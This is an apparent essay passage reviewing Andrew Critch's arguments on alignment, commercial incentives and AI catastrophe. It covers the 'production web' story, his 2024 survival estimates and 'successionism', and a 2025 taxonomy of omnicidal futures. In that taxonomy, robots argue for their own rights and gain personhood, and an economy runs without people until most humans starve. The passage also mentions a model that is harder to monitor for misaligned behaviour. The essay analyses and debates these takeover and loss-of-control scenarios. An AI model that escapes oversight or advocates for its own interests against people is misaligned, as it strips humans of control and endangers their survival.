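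The objections from Kosoy and Christiano seem right about the story as Critch first told it, because the owners in it lose everything to machines that supposedly serve them. But if the production web is a failure of single-single alignment, it is also a counterexample to the claim that commercial incentives will solve that problem, because its companies had every reason to keep their systems aligned and still failed. Christiano asked Critch how he reconciled the story with his view that incentives would be enough.

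### Could aligned systems design the cooperation?

Kosoy offered another reason to put single-single alignment first. People who had it could ask their AI systems to work out how AI systems should cooperate. Even uncooperative systems would have a reason to change themselves into cooperative ones if they thought there was a small chance the others would do the same. She was not certain of this and wanted more research. She also thought serving several users with one system would need its own research, because somebody has to decide how to balance their aims.

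Critch had already called leaving such questions to future AI "a terrible idea" in his 2020 post. If people haven't studied how to combine many people's wishes, they can't judge whether a system's answer is reasonable. He would rather build systems that fit into society from the start, because they are open to inspection and visibly fair, than build ones that don't and hope they work out that their users want them to change.

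Kosoy's proposal has the same weakness as the plan to have AI do the alignment research, because people may not be able to check the answer. But it could still save a lot of work if checking an answer is easier than producing one. The proposal also depends on when people ask, because a company already losing customers to faster rivals might not wait for its AI to negotiate a slower pace for everyone.

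Another reader of the 2020 post doubted that the market would provide even single-single alignment. This reader expected technology companies to release systems with "slipshod alignment", good enough to pass an internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits but not to prevent a catastrophe. If so, researchers would have to make a special effort on both kinds of alignment, because the free market might not provide either.

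The reader also used two of Critch's arguments to support the opposite conclusion. If better alignment methods existed, governments could more easily demand that companies stop selling products that do things nobody wants. Cooperation may also depend on alignment, because a system that helps two people draw up a contract, within limits set by a third, has to understand and follow what each of them wants. If it does this only roughly, the contract may fail in the cases where it matters most.

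### What would change Critch's mind

During the 2021 debate, Critch said he would send new researchers into alignment instead if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what they want. He did not expect that to happen, given how the industry works.

Christiano objected that the companies in the production web are also trying, and failing. Critch's test measures effort, but the fifth premise of the commercial argument is about results. Researchers have a reason to go elsewhere if a company tries hard and succeeds, but a company that tries hard and fails might need them badly, particularly if it lacks ideas rather than money.

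By Critch's test, nothing had changed by late 2026. The leading companies were training their models to follow instructions, auditing them and moving more staff to safety work. But *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had raised concerns because it was harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour. In the same week, the heads of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown. They would have less need for one if their companies had solved the problem or expected to solve it soon.

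A better test would be whether faults persist despite the effort, and whether outsiders find solutions that companies would not have found themselves. Järviniemi and colleagues' study of Mythos 5 is some evidence that outsiders contribute, although the researchers worked at a government institute and mainly described the fault rather than fixing it.

### Critch's views in 2024

By June 2024, Critch had softened his second reason. He no longer treated the earlier arrival of more capable AI as plainly bad, because waiting could also be dangerous. For instance, companies might keep adding computing power, and somebody might then invent a much more capable system that could use all of it at once.

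Critch's main point was now that no technical field is safe in itself. A developer can ask an obedient model to help build a dangerous one, and can use interpretability tools to speed up its own work. He wrote in a comment that nobody can tell whether purely technical research will help or harm people unless they have a social model, meaning an account of how companies, governments and others will use the research. One reader replied that this doesn't make alignment research a poor choice. The reader argued that if AI is more likely to destroy the world because nobody can control it than because it obeys the wrong people, making it more obedient helps on average, whoever uses it.

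Later that year, Critch explained in another post why he had started a company that uses AI in healthcare. He gave humanity about a 15% chance of surviving the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do. He gave about a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first such systems and die out as a result. He gave another 50% to "industrial dehumanization", in which people keep control at first but gradually hand the economy over to machines until it no longer supports human life. Critch confirmed in a reply that the two don't overlap, so a loss of control that led to an economy without people counts toward the 35%.

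These numbers are why he still preferred to work on the second danger. It can kill people only in the 65% of cases where they survive the first, so its probability in those cases is 50/65, or about 77%. Completely solving only the first problem would raise the chance of survival from 15% to about 23%, while solving only the second would raise it to 65%.

This arithmetic leaves out how hard each problem is to solve, and few people share his estimates. His estimates had also changed in a way that makes alignment more important. In 2021 he put the chance of a takeover by a single power or system at no more than 3%, and in 2024 he put the chance of losing control of an early AGI at 35%. The increase is large, though the two events are not quite the same. He wrote that he was glad people were working on making AI obedient, because it would help with much of that 35%.

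He also said he didn't join them because loss of control was no longer neglected among effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways to do good and many of whom fear an AI catastrophe. That may be a good reason for one more worried person to work on something else. But it isn't evidence that companies would do the work by default, since many of the people doing it had motives other than profit.

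### Owners who don't mind

The 2024 post also gave a better answer to Christiano's question about why owners would let their companies abandon humanity, which is that some owners might not object. Critch uses the word "successionism" for accepting that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he estimated that more than 1% of AI developers accept this, and perhaps as many as 10%. An AI system could obey such an owner perfectly while helping to build an economy with no place for people. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, this would be a social failure with no failure of direct alignment.

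The estimate comes from Critch's own conversations, and people may be more willing to say such things than to act on them. Shulman's point about governments also applies here. As one reader noted, people who strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power, so the greater difficulty may be getting them to agree that extinction is coming.

Critch wanted to protect industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming and education. Companies in those industries would have a financial interest in keeping people alive, and they would lobby for laws that helped people survive. His own company collected patients' medical records, researched their questions and helped them prepare for appointments. Readers asked how people could keep such laws in place once machines controlled the economy. Critch agreed that laws alone would not be enough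 and that people would have to keep some economic or political power, so he wanted these industries to grow stronger early.

Another reader suggested that these industries probably weren't neglected, because so many businesses were already working in them. This is Critch's own argument about alignment, applied to healthcare. Patients will pay for useful medical AI, so companies have good reason to build it without help from people worried about extinction. Critch therefore has to argue that somebody with his aims would run such a company differently, for instance by lobbying for people to keep control. Alignment researchers can make a similar argument for working at an AI company.

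In a November 2024 podcast interview, Doom Debates' *Andrew Critch vs. Liron Shapira*, Critch gives the same overall figure of 85% and says he considers the slower route most likely. He has since published another version of the story, without probabilities, in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025). The paper sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone by who, if anyone, intends it. In the case where nobody does, robots become companions, then win legal rights, join the workforce as persons in their own right and outnumber human voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most of the remaining people starve.

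These robots have no owners, so the question of whether they serve their owners' wishes doesn't apply. Single-single alignment matters only earlier in the story, while people still own the machines and are deciding whether to free them. Shulman's reply would apply at that stage, because people with honest AI advisers would have to ignore the advisers' warnings to free the robots. That is easier to imagine in Critch and Tsimerman's story because many people regard their robots as friends and the robots argue for their own rights, in some cases because somebody trained or asked them to.
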